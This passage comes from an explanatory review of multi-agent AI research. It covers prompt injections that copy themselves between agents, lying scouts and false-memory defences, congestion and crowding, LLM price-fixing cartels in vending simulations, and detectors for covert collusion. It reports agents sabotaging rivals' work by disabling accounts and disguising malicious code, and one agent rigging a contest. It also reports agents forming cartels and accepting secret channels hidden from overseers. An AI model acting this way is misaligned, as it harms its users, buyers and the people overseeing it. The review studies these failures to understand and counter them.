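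The model doesn't account for agents receiving the same message more than once, which slows growth as fewer of them remain uncompromised. Agents also don't respond independently. If a whole team runs on the same language model with similar instructions, the true c for a given message may be close to 0 or close to 1.

### Early experiments with self-copying messages

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied how malicious prompts spread between agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They credit Cohen and colleagues with an earlier worm that spread between users' email assistants. Lee and Tiwari first tested teams in which each agent handed its work to the next. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, an ordinary injection rarely got past the second agent. An injection that also made each agent repeat it could reach later agents, though its success rate was about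 20% lower than when all agents shared the full conversation.

Lee and Tiwari then simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. One agent started out compromised. The message took an average of 4.7 turns to reach every agent in the 10-agent town and 6.3 in the 20-agent town. It spread quickly at first, then slowed as fewer uncompromised agents remained.

Another version of the message died out after three turns. Each agent could recall only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model rated them. The version that spread manipulated this rating and scored 10 out of 10, while the one that died out scored 1.94. Memories rated more important soon displaced it, so compromised agents stopped passing it on. In the model, this lowered m, the number of agents each compromised agent forwarded the message to, until m × c fell below 1.

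These results are mainly of historical interest because the models are old, the townspeople had no real tasks to protect, and the researchers compromised the first agent by replacing its instructions directly. But how the second version died out is still relevant to current systems. It shows that a network can stop an attack by limiting how long agents keep a message, even if the agents obey the message while they have it.

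### Can agents catch a lying colleague?

If agents doubted one another more, c would be lower. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tests whether Claude models can tell when to doubt a source. In each run, an agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it can't observe, relying on reports from four scripted scouts whose information partly overlaps. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody tells the agent that any source might be unreliable. The agent can work out who is lying because false reports eventually contradict honest ones.

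As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy at choosing routes fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules: trusting every scout, and dropping a scout once two others have contradicted it. Newer models behaved more like the second rule. This is a fairly easy test of deception, though, because the scouts follow a script and three of the four are always honest. The three false auditors on Microsoft's platform agreed with one another, so checking for contradictions among them wouldn't have exposed the lie.

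Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) found in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* that telling agents to be suspicious, though an easy defence, can make them less cooperative. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them instructions that would lead the team to destroy its equipment. They also measured how often agents accepted odd but harmless requests. The agents ran on OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

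| Defence | Laboratory survived | Harmless odd requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Told to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Told to resist and warn others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Given a false memory of refusing an attack | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Given a false memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

On average, safety instructions prevented about 11 more disasters in every 100 simulations but made agents reject around 26 to 35 more harmless requests in every 100. In the worst case, a version of GPT-4o went from accepting 91.7% of harmless requests to accepting 16.7%. The false memories gave similar protection with almost no increase in rejected harmless requests, perhaps because they were examples of a specific attack rather than general instructions to be suspicious.

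This is encouraging, but Peigné and colleagues used only 12 attack messages and didn't adapt them to the defences. The defences in the previous section also did well until someone adapted the attacks to them. The researchers acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, since a team could reject many of them and still do its normal work.

Anthropic's other experiment shows how a team can make worse decisions when its members don't listen to a lone agent. Four agents choose between two options, such as two people to hire. The facts they all share favour the worse option, but individual agents also hold facts that point to the better one. To choose correctly, the agents must share those facts and persuade the others. A single agent with all the facts got almost every case right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of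 other models did so only 17–36% of the time.

Suppose four agents are comparing laptops for the same buyer. Three report that a model is excellent, and the fourth reports that its battery is a fire risk. The others should revise their assessments if the fourth has read a genuine recall notice, but not if it has read a fake one planted by a rival seller. Its message may look the same in both cases, so a rule to distrust any agent that disagrees with the majority would protect the buyer from a fake notice but expose them to a dangerous battery when the notice is genuine.

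Anthropic concludes that making agents more or less trusting overall would fix one of these failures and worsen the other. This seems right for a general instruction to be suspicious, but other improvements may avoid the trade-off. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, probably because it was better at judging individual claims. Anthropic also points out that people have safeguards beyond their own judgement. The risk to their reputation discourages lying, and courts can protect a lone witness while discounting testimony from someone with a stake in the case. Agents with different owners mostly have no equivalent safeguards yet.

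## How do agents with honest owners get in each other's way?

Agents with honest owners interfere with each other for three main reasons. They may have incompatible goals, so that one agent can succeed only if another fails. They may share a resource, such as a website or a stock of tickets, and together demand more than it can supply. Or they may all make the same choice at once, crowding one option while another goes unused.

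### Three agents rewrite one program

In August 2026, Anthropic tested how agents behave when their goals are incompatible. It gave three copies of the same model access to a machine running a Python program and told each copy to move the program to a different programming language. Only one version could end up in use, and the copies didn't know about each other at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. It says behaviour in real deployments inspired the test.

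With every model, the agents soon treated one another's work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it, though nobody had told them to attack anything. They disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four kinds by how they ended. Some ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, and some by passivity, when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce, when all three agents agreed on a resolution. The rest never settled.

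Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. In many of the successful episodes, the agents cleaned up their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked a human to step in.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because it counts only how episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and later reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action faster. Even a short lockout could be expensive for a business that depends on the program.

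A truce may also fail the agents' users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one, the agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. Rust won, and the losing agents gave up the tasks their users had set. This ended the fight, but the choice of language belonged to the users, who could have settled it in a short conversation.

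The test made sabotage easy because the agents had administrator powers over the shared machine. A shopping agent can't delete a rival buyer's account, but coding agents often have broad powers. The companies that Reid and colleagues interviewed reported that different employees' agents already encounter each other in shared codebases.

Agents with the same goal can still block each other's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game in a shared codebase. In the groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few reached the shared version, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still got most changes accepted. All the games were bad. Keeping to separate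 files is a reasonable way to avoid conflict in a codebase, but it doesn't work when agents compete for a single item, such as two hundred agents trying to get the same laptop.

### How a harmless request becomes a flood

Suppose 50 agents share a service that can handle 100 requests a second. If each agent sends one request a second, half the capacity goes unused. If each sends 30, the service receives 1,500 requests a second, 15 times its capacity.

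An agent can have a good reason to send 30 requests a second. Suppose the overloaded service picks 100 of the 1,500 requests at random. An agent that sends 30 has about an 88% chance of getting at least one through in that second. If one agent sends a single request while the other 49 keep sending 30, its chance is about 7%. So when the others flood the service, each agent does better by joining in. About 12% of agents then get nothing in a given second, even though the service could have handled two requests from every agent. A real service would probably do worse, since rejecting requests also uses some of its capacity.

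Anthropic observed a flood like this when it asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they quickly set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500. Nearly all of the traffic was wasted, but it is hard to say how much useful work it prevented without knowing how many jobs the system could have accepted. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

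Overuse does more lasting damage when a resource takes time to recover. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) simulates four agents that each manage a household-like electricity supply, with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. They share a reserve, and each agent's goal is to keep its own supply running. The agents drew the reserve below a level the environment could have sustained, which left less electricity for all of them later. Nobody had told them to preserve the reserve, so the experiment does not show how much such an instruction would have helped.

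Even one or two agents can use up a resource if nothing makes them stop. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual computers. Twenty researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them. One researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, but didn't tell them when to stop. The exchange ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, so the cost was small.

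A more ordinary request had a similar effect. A researcher asked an agent to note the time of its last check in a file and to watch whether the file went out of date. The agent started two background programs that would run forever, then reported that setup was complete. In another test, about ten emails with 10-megabyte attachments overloaded a mail server. The researchers provoked these failures on purpose, so the cases don't show how often honest owners would cause them by accident.

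### Tickets, appointments and full baskets

Shops and booking sites are exposed to overuse because they let customers hold items before paying. The average number of items on hold equals the rate of new holds multiplied by how long each hold lasts. If 200 agents an hour each put a laptop in a basket for 15 minutes, about 50 laptops are on hold at any moment. A shop with 40 in stock would look sold out most of the time.

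Placing a hold on an item takes a person some effort, which limits how many holds people place. An agent can hold a laptop at five shops while it compares them, with almost no effort from its user. If every agent does this, each shop gets up to five times as many holds from the same number of buyers. The same happens with doctors' appointments if agents reserve several for each patient.

When tickets go on sale at ten o'clock, an agent that checks the page every second is more likely to get one than an agent that checks every minute. Other agents then have to check more often to keep up, as in the job queue. A limit on requests per account would slow this escalation, though one person could get around it by running several accounts.

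### When every agent makes the same choice

Copies of the same model tend to respond to a situation in the same way. Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on an early version of its fantasy game, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the codebase) with the same name. When Anthropic asked agents to each build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. In a repeated game where players gain by cooperating but can profit by betraying each other, all the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. Similar behaviour may also make it easier for agents to collude, as they did in Anthropic's pricing game.

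Correlated mistakes can be serious, unlike a nuisance such as a duplicate branch name. Suppose each of 50 agents has a 2% chance of making a certain error on a given day. If the errors are independent, about one agent fails on an average day, and all 50 practically never fail together. If the agents are copies that always act alike, none fail on 98% of days and all 50 fail on the other 2%. Both cases average one failure a day, but a company that can easily deal with one failure may not survive 50 at once.

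A second copy of a model can also be a poor check on the first. Shapira and colleagues emailed two agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor controlled the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking whoever was using the owner's chat account to confirm that they were the owner. An impostor in control of that account would have confirmed it too. The agents then treated their agreement as extra evidence, although both had relied on the same flawed check.

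Correlated choices are especially harmful when agents need to spread out. Economists and physicists have long studied this through the El Farol bar problem, in which people decide whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. If everyone reasons alike, the bar is full one week and empty the next. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) finds that language-model agents coordinate no better in such settings than people or simple programs.

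In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose between two identical roads each day. A trip took 20 minutes, plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers would probably switch to that road. About 96% of the agents took the other road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes.

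The warning discouraged agents from making the move it predicted. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, each agent on the crowded road took 95 minutes and could have cut this to 26 minutes if it alone had switched roads. The agents had their own travel times from the previous five days, but they still hadn't spread out after 100 rounds.

These agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning. The effect was much weaker in some other set-ups. With reasoning on, the same model averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. The warning added only about 3 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded one road even without the warning. All the agents' instructions also told them to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this kind of overthinking.

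Groups of 20 people who received the same warning did better, averaging about 62 minutes. Some people consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it, which may be why the two roads stayed balanced.

### Nine jobs and two servers

An experiment with computer servers more closely resembles a ticket sale. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one job each and a last chance to complete it. One server could take six jobs and the other could take two, so the group could complete eight. The larger server had just recovered from a failure. The official status report still listed it as down, but every agent also received a true record showing that the server had completed a job.

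Four of the five models sent all or nearly all of their valid requests to the larger server, which completed six jobs and rejected the rest. The smaller server was idle or nearly idle. An agent that expected the other eight to choose the larger server would have had a 67% chance of success there and a guaranteed place at the smaller one. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, tended to choose the smaller server, and its groups completed 4.88 jobs on average.

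The agents couldn't see one another's choices, but they were copies of the same model and received identical text, so they all had the same probability of choosing each option. Nine such agents do best when each picks the larger server 74% of the time, which completes 7.40 jobs on average. Telling two of the models how many agents were competing didn't fix the problem.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's text, without saying what it was for. In one condition, all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in another they received different numbers. This table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of eight.

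| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Giving each agent a different, meaningless number recovered most of the lost work for Sol and Gemini. Sol's groups did worse when all the agents shared a number, so the benefit came from the numbers being different. The numbers had little effect on Haiku and Luna, so a platform couldn't rely on this method for every model.

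Making the same choice causes a loss only when the chosen option is too small. With six jobs left instead of nine, Haiku agents still all chose the larger server, and it completed every job. An extra round also removed the loss. Crowding is therefore likely to matter most for scarce things that sell out quickly, such as concert tickets.

### Do these results apply to a mixture of models?

Most of these experiments used copies of one model, whereas buyers on a real shopping site will use agents from several companies. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more than those in its tests, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. It still expects them to act more alike than people would.

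Two copies of the same model can behave differently just because they have had different conversations. When a researcher in Shapira and colleagues' study separately asked two Claude Opus 4.6 agents to move a file, one agreed and the other refused. The agents later discussed the request with each other and agreed on the more cautious policy.

Mixing models helps only if they differ on the choice in question. In the server experiment, a group made up of GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 would have done no better than copies of any one of them, because all four nearly always chose the same server. Gemini chose the smaller server 68% of the time. A group of six Sol agents and three Gemini agents would therefore complete about 7.7 jobs on average, which is better than either model managed alone. (The choices were simultaneous, so it seems safe to combine the two models'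 results in this way.)

Some evidence also suggests that diversity among agents can make overload worse. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity. A mixture of models increased overload when the resource was scarce, while overload fell to near zero when it was plentiful. The agents used very small models from families such as GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about current agents, but it is a reason not to assume that a mixed population is safe.

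Agents from different companies can also become alike by talking to each other. In the AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, 27 agents from several model families work together for eight hours a day. Kozobarich describes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* how one agent led others to stop work by announcing that it was finishing for the day. In another case, the agents praised and extended one another's ideas for a scavenger hunt, and within five minutes the hunt had become a worldwide project with buried time capsules and an analytics dashboard.

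The Village agents also played a game in which some of them were secretly saboteurs. One accidentally admitted its role in the group chat and then denied having admitted it. Another agent produced the timestamped record, but the group still doubted it because the denial was so confident. Kozobarich observed the project from outside and nobody ran a comparison group, so it isn't clear how much the mixture of models mattered, though it evidently didn't prevent the agents from conforming.

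Real populations will also include people, who can adapt to what agents do. Ezaki and colleagues put people and GPT-5.4 mini agents on the same two roads and gave all of them the warning. With 5 agents and 15 people, both groups averaged about 61 minutes. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents kept crowding one road and the people increasingly took the other. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. If real agents behaved this way, the users who had delegated the choice would have longer travel times, and the overall average of 71 minutes would not show this difference.

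## When do agents collude, and can it be detected?

Similar agents tend to act alike, which can be profitable for their owners even when nobody asked the agents to cooperate. For example, when sellers' agents all keep their prices high, the sellers earn more than they would by undercutting one another, and the buyers pay for it. Acting alike can also backfire, as when agents all choose the same road and make one another late.

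### Explicit, tacit and hidden collusion

Sellers collude explicitly when they agree in words, for example by setting a minimum price over email. They collude tacitly when, without any agreement, each keeps its price high because it expects the others to cut their prices if it does. Collusion is hidden when sellers communicate in a way that an overseer can't see or recognise. Researchers have shown that language models can communicate covertly in messages that look innocent.

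The laptop buyer overpays in all of these cases, but the evidence differs. Explicit collusion leaves a record of the agreement, tacit collusion leaves only the prices, and hidden collusion may leave messages that seem harmless.

Parties that don't compete with each other can also collude. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing collusion among language models, describes work by Affonso on "vertical" tacit collusion between a platform and its sellers. Each independently learns tactics that exploit the biases of shopping agents. These tactics reinforce each other and leave the buyer worse off, even without any agreement between the platform and the sellers.

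### When a price agreement holds

Suppose four sellers' agents offer the same product to 100 buyers each round. A unit costs each seller 10, and the agents have agreed to charge 20. Buyers choose the cheapest offer and split evenly if prices are equal, so each seller serves 25 buyers and makes a profit of 250 a round.

An agent that charges 19.99 instead would serve all 100 buyers and earn about 1,000. But if the other three charge 10 from then on, nobody makes any further profit, so the agent that broke the agreement gets about 1,000 once and then nothing.

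Whether this is worth it depends on the weight, δ, that the agent gives to the next round compared with the current one. The weight is below 1 if the owner prefers to have money sooner, or if the market might close before the next round. Keeping the agreement is worth

250 + 250δ + 250δ² + … = 250/(1 − δ)

which is at least 1,000 if δ is at least 0.75. More generally, if n equal sellers share a total profit of P in each round, keeping the agreement is worth P/(n(1 − δ)) and breaking it is worth about P. The agreement therefore holds if

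δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.875 for eight, so an agreement is harder to keep when there are more sellers.

Automated sellers can easily meet this condition because their rounds are short. If an owner discounts future money by 10% a year and the agent changes its price daily, the next round's weight δ is more than 0.999. Buyers are better protected when sellers are slow to notice each other's price cuts. If the other sellers take L rounds to notice a cut, the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n. With four sellers and a delay of five rounds, the minimum δ rises from 0.75 to about 0.94. Publishing every seller's price helps buyers compare offers, but it also removes this delay.

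Agreements are weaker when agents forgive cheating. In the example, an agent that breaks the agreement gains an extra 750, then loses 250 in each round of punishment. If the others return to the high price after only one or two rounds, cheating is profitable however patient the agent is.

The condition shows only when an agreement *can* hold. Four patient sellers may still compete, and the calculation doesn't explain how they would settle on 20. It also assumes that nobody knows when the market will end. If everyone knows which round is the last, each seller should cheat in that round because no punishment can follow, and so also in the round before, and so on back to the start. People often cooperate in such games anyway, and language models seem to as well.

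### From pricing programs to language models

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn tacit collusion on their own. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates how profitable each price is in each situation and increasingly picks the best one. They learned to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging messages. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut prices too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. This is a temporary form of the punishment in the example above. According to *Institutional AI*, how stable such results are depends on the timing of price changes and on what each program can observe.

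Q-learning programs need a great deal of practice against one another before they reach this point. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that language models given the pricing job quickly reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. This makes it harder to dismiss such collusion as unlikely outside the laboratory. The models kept prices high partly because their reasoning favoured avoiding a price war. The prompt affected how high prices went, and seemingly harmless phrases made a substantial difference, so an owner could write instructions that encourage collusion without realising it.

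Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up the products. *Institutional AI* summarises a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to produce. The firms had memory of earlier rounds but no direct way to communicate, yet they still specialised in different goods. A price monitor that compares sellers of the same product could miss this, because each product may end up with only one main seller.

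### Anthropic's pricing game

In August 2026, Anthropic published a pricing game with three to eight agents. All paid the same wholesale price for a product, and each aimed to maximise its own profit.

The agents began colluding almost immediately when they had a private channel. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic then removed all direct communication and left only a public board listing everyone's prices, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny.

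The explicit agreements are stronger evidence of collusion than the identical prices. Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with the same costs who compete fiercely should also end up charging the same price, close to wholesale. Anthropic describes the matched prices as collusion but doesn't report how far above wholesale they were. It also doesn't say which models played or how many times it ran the game, so the result doesn't show how often agents collude.

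Still, the second half of the game is a reason to doubt that closing private channels would be enough to prevent collusion. Each agent could notice a price cut on the public board within one round, and in the calculation above, agreements are easiest to keep when cuts can be noticed that quickly.

### Would an agent accept a secret advantage?

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would choose to collude in secret, whereas Anthropic's agents had no choice about having a private channel. The agents played two four-player games, a bluffing card game and a game in which players gathered apples and had to keep a shared river clean so that more would grow. An agent was offered either a secret channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for the two of them. The standard offer stated that the tool was unfair to everyone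 else. The agent could refuse without a penalty, and if it accepted, its chosen partner also had to agree.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But accepting a tool didn't always lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer but often invited Claude, which refused, so only 30% of its channel offers and 3% of its hint offers resulted in a working tool.

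Some of these results depended heavily on the prompt. The original instructions told agents to maximise survival and points. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed that goal, acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14% for GPT-4.1 and to 24% for DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open models that had accepted before still accepted almost every time, as did GPT-4.1 when offered a secret channel.

The refusals also depended on wording. When the description was neutral and didn't mention unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral version.

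Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer in every version, which seems too strict. Companies use private channels for many legitimate purposes, so an agent that accepts one without being told that it harms anyone hasn't clearly agreed to collude. Claude's refusals are hard to interpret because it also refused fair tools that were available to every player. Qwen accepted the fair tools and refused the unfair ones, so its refusals are better evidence that a model can distinguish between them, at least when the difference is stated explicitly.

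The researchers tested what happened after acceptance on only four small open models. Alliance members coordinated against the other players and gained a lasting lead. In the card game, however, the hints told them not to challenge their partner's bluffs, so agents that followed the hints were obeying instructions as much as acting strategically. The secret channel is the better test because the agents wrote their own messages there.

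### Cartels among vending machines

The vending-machine simulations of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, are closer to a real business. In one, Vending-Bench Arena, agents run competing machines at the same location. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which the agents competed for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms.

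Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena in early 2026, as Futurism reported. Its instructions probably contributed. According to BusinessDay, the model had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year. Most businesses would use milder language, but an instruction to maximise profit is ordinary, and Anthropic's agents had much the same goal when they agreed on their price floors.

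Collusion has not risen or fallen steadily in later models. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026), Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors did, and it made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations that the company uses internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude.

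Vending Times describes a test, published in August, in which Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents began to coordinate prices when they learned that their vending machines would share a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 proposed or joined several such schemes and broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

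The theory predicts that truces will break when punishment is weak. With three equal sellers, cheating once earns the cheater an extra two thirds of the total profit, and each round of punishment costs the cheater one third. Cheating is therefore still profitable if rivals make peace after a single round. Real vending machines sell many products to customers who don't all compare prices, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that the agents proposed cartels more readily than they could sustain them. That is somewhat reassuring for buyers, but it may not last if later models learn to enforce their agreements.

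TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 at one point recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar coordination by proposing price floors or a division of products. Ignorance of the law therefore doesn't seem to explain the behaviour. These runs don't show whether an explicit ban in the owner's instructions would have stopped it.

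### German petrol stations

All the evidence so far comes from simulations, and the best-known evidence from a real market concerns older pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices.

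Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. Software that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations without competitors, so it's more likely that the programs weakened competition. However, the researchers couldn't observe how the programs made decisions and had to infer which stations were using them.

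Software also commonly competes with other software in online retail. *Institutional AI* cites a 2016 study by Chen and colleagues that found automatic repricing widespread on Amazon Marketplace. This finding doesn't show that the repricing programs colluded, or that sellers now use language models instead.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of collusion involving the shopping agents that people now use, perhaps because these agents are still so new. The main danger to their users is probably collusion among the sellers' agents.

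### Colosseum and the cost of collusion

Agents can also collude inside a team that is supposed to work together. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 made this worry more concrete. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for measuring such collusion in three kinds of teamwork: dividing up software jobs, moving patients and supplies between hospitals, and scheduling meetings. The agents discuss what to do, then each makes its own choices, and a formula scores the result for the whole team.

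The score makes it possible to measure collusion by regret, which here means the value that the team lost:

regret = score without collusion − actual score

Suppose six agents divide up a list of software jobs, and the result would normally be worth 100 points. If two of them privately agree to take the easy jobs and the result is worth 88, the regret, meaning the value lost, is 12 points.

A team can also lose 12 points through incompetence, so Nakamura and colleagues checked who bore the loss. For each agent, they calculated how many more points it could have earned by changing only its own choice. If the two suspected colluders could each have earned 1 more point and the other four could each have earned 5 more, the colluders have an advantage of 4. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 read the conversations and rate the signs of collusion from 0 to 5. Its ratings agreed with the consensus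 of human raters about as well as an individual human's did.

In the main experiment, which was repeated with 19 models, two agents received a private channel but no suggestion that they use it against the others. The private channel raised the average rating for collusive talk by 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The colluders' advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel had no detectable effect on what the agents did.

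The paper's headline figure, that about 58% of models showed collusion in their actions, is not evidence of collusion. It counts the 11 of 19 models that had a higher advantage with the private channel than without it, and about half would come out higher by chance even if the channel had no effect. The clearest sign of an effect came from GPT-4.1 mini, whose advantage rose by 2.18 over 50 set-ups (95% interval 0.07 to 4.30). The researchers chose it for this longer test because it had already shown a large effect, so the result is probably inflated. They describe the test as exploratory.

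The rating for collusive talk rose by at least one point in 15 of the 19 models when the two agents were told to maximise their joint reward, but in only two when they had the channel without that instruction. In a test of Kimi K2, more aggressive instructions, which encouraged deception, gave the colluders less of an advantage than the instruction to maximise joint reward.

### Why talk and action diverge

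Nakamura and colleagues use the phrase "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude and then don't. Sometimes the agents are bad at colluding. A pair of Kimi K2 agents gained little even when they could choose their jobs first, because they passed over better options that were still available. In other tests, colluders who claimed authority or offered to trade favours sometimes did worse than colluders who tried no persuasion, because they all went for the same job, a crowding problem like the one in the two-road experiment.

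Colluders may also lack the power to carry out a plan. In the hospital simulation, agents that ran single departments often had too few ways to benefit themselves. A coalition that included the agent in charge of distributing supplies succeeded much more reliably.

The opposite mismatch, where two agents gain an advantage while their messages look like ordinary teamwork, is more worrying for an overseer. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent short, direct messages, and its rating for collusive talk didn't change when it got a private channel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote longer messages and showed more willingness to coordinate, and its rating rose with a private channel. The rating may therefore partly reflect how talkative a model is. In the simplest version of the rating, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so an average rise of half a point could be innocent.

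Two countermeasures significantly reduced collusion in these tests. One was auditing the private channel, and the other was checking agents' claims against shared records before other agents acted on them. Both are practical for a company that owns the whole team. The regret measure is harder to apply to a marketplace, because it requires a list of suspected colluders and an agreed score for the group, and competing sellers have no common score.

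### What can an outsider infer?

A marketplace operator usually can't inspect the models or private instructions of its sellers' agents. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a detector that uses only the messages, tool calls and timing the operator can observe, perhaps for only some of the agents. In the paper's example, suppliers' agents on a procurement platform secretly agree who will win each contract. Every bid looks reasonable on its own, so the detector searches for patterns across many rounds.

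One of its tests checks whether an agent's behaviour is a better predictor of who will win than it should be. Another shuffles the agents' identities in the records and checks whether the real pattern stands out from the shuffled ones. Suppose four suppliers win 12 contracts in a strict rotation. If each had an equal and independent chance of winning every contract, a strict rotation, in any order, would occur about once in 700,000 times. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but collusion isn't the only alternative. A supplier that has just won a large contract may be too busy to bid low on the next, so honest suppliers could also take turns.

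Four suppliers can agree on a winner while conveying very little information per round. The less they convey, the more closely their behaviour resembles that of honest agents, and Ghanem argues that below a certain rate no statistical detector of this kind can do better than guessing. He has not yet run the experiments and labels the paper's results as placeholders, so the paper offers a design and a theoretical limit but no measured error rates.

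To limit false alarms, the operator chooses an acceptable rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, and sets the threshold so that the detector flags only that share of markets known to be honest. Even at 1%, most accusations can be wrong. If 100 of 10,000 markets are collusive and the detector catches 80 of them, it also flags 99 honest markets. At 0.1%, it would flag about 10 honest markets, but it would probably catch fewer collusive ones too. To set a threshold that strict, the operator needs records from roughly 1,000 markets that it knows to be honest.

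### A monitor that flagged almost everything

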